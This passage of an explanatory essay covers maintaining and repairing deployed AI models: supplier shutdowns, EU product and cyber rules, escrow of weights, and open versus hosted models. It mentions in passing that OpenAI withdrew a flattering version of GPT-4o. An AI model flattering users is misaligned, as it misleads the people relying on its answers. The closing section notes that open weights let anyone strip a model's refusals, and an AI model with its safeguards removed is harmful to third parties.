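Owners also need to plan, which is hard if they don't know what they already spend. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the US Department of Defense needed to better capture and report the costs of sustaining the software in its weapons. A trained model adds expenses that a software budget may not include, such as collecting new examples and paying experts to label them. A military target-recognition model would need new images whenever an opponent changed its vehicles or camouflage, and the model's owner would not control the timing.

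### Copies that no supplier can correct

Legal duties and savings don't help if the supplier can't reach the product. A robot may be in a house with no internet connection, or its owner may have switched off automatic updates, as the Cyber Resilience Act allows. The manufacturer can still publish a correction and send a warning, but somebody has to install the correction. Airlines did so for the A320 because an authority could forbid the aircraft to fly, but nobody does the same for household robots.

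Sometimes the supplier no longer exists. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its talking robot for children, would probably stop working because it depended on the company's online service. Embodied prepared an update that let owners connect the robot to a server program they could run themselves. Families could keep using their robots because the company acted while it still had staff and could send updates.

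Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that is closing must inform the authorities and, as far as it can, its users before it stops operating. It doesn't have to hand over the weights or the signing keys. If the company made its products outside the EU, an injured person may be able to claim from the importer. Otherwise, the Product Liability Directive allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers.

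One remedy is escrow, in which a company deposits the material needed for repairs with a third party, who releases it if the company closes or ends support. Businesses have long done this with the source code of ordinary programs. For a robot, the deposit would need to contain the weights, the serving code, the training recipe and the acceptance tests. Releasing the signing key would be a mistake, since anyone who obtained it could send software to every robot at once. It would be safer for the last official update to let each owner approve a new key by pressing a button on the robot.

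A supplier cannot change or withdraw open weights once people have downloaded them. If it finds that its model can be made to leak personal information, it can release a better version and ask people to switch, but the old copies keep working, so nobody has to. Most of the migrations that Kim studied happened only after the supplier had shut down the old model, and users of downloaded weights have even less reason to hurry because their old model still runs.

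EU lawmakers have accepted this limit in at least one rule. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will forbid the sale of systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, including general image systems that lack reasonable safeguards. If users get around the safeguards, the provider must correct the problem, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it distributes the system. The preamble names open-source releases as a case where this matters. A company that has published an image generator's weights can't watch for misuse and block it as it could if the system ran only on its own servers.

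A hosted model, by contrast, stays under its provider's control. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o from every ChatGPT user because it had never given out a copy. It later used the same control to take GPT-4o away from people who relied on it. Hosting makes a dangerous model easy to withdraw, but it also leaves an owner who needs the model with no way to keep it.

### Why open weights can help owners

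An owner who holds the weights doesn't need the supplier's consent to repair them. If the home robot's model had been open, an independent company could have collected pictures of the new glass doors after 2032, trained an adapter and sold it to thousands of households for a few euros each. Volunteers might have done it for free. The owner could also have hired someone to test the last official update and found that the gripper closed too hard.

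Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds an open-source component into its product must check that the component doesn't weaken the product's security. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in the component, it must report the problem to whoever maintains the component and address it in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation. One manufacturer's repair can then reach other users of the component. How well this will work for model weights is uncertain, because a repaired model may suit the company that retrained it but perform worse for others.

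The Product Liability Directive also places responsibility on somebody who can fix defects. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity, but a company that puts such a model into a robot and sells the robot is liable for defects in the model as well. The company can retrain the model, which the original volunteers may not have time to do.

Independent repairers also take on a legal risk. Under the Directive, a business that substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's approval and puts it back on the market is liable as its manufacturer, except for defects in parts that the modification didn't affect. Those parts are usually easy to identify after a mechanical repair. But a repairer who retrains the robot's model to recognise glass doors may also have changed how it recognises children, and could find it very hard to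 prove that an accident had nothing to do with the repair. The rule protects the public from careless repairs, but it may mean that nobody is willing to repair an abandoned robot.

Besides the weights, a repairer needs the original tests and training data. Without the tests, they can't easily tell what a correction has broken. They need the training data so they can mix in old examples when teaching the model something new, which helps keep it from forgetting what it learned before. Many open models are released without the tests or the training data.

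The most serious objection is that anyone who can repair a model can also damage it. If a repairer can teach the robot about glass doors, somebody else can remove its refusal to point a camera through a neighbour's window. For a model that could help people make biological weapons, the possible harm to strangers is far greater than the benefit to owners of being able to repair it, and unlearning gives weak protection once the weights are public. Misuse of a household robot's vision model could do much less damage, so publishing the weights and the tests when its manufacturer stops supporting it would probably prevent more harm than it caused.
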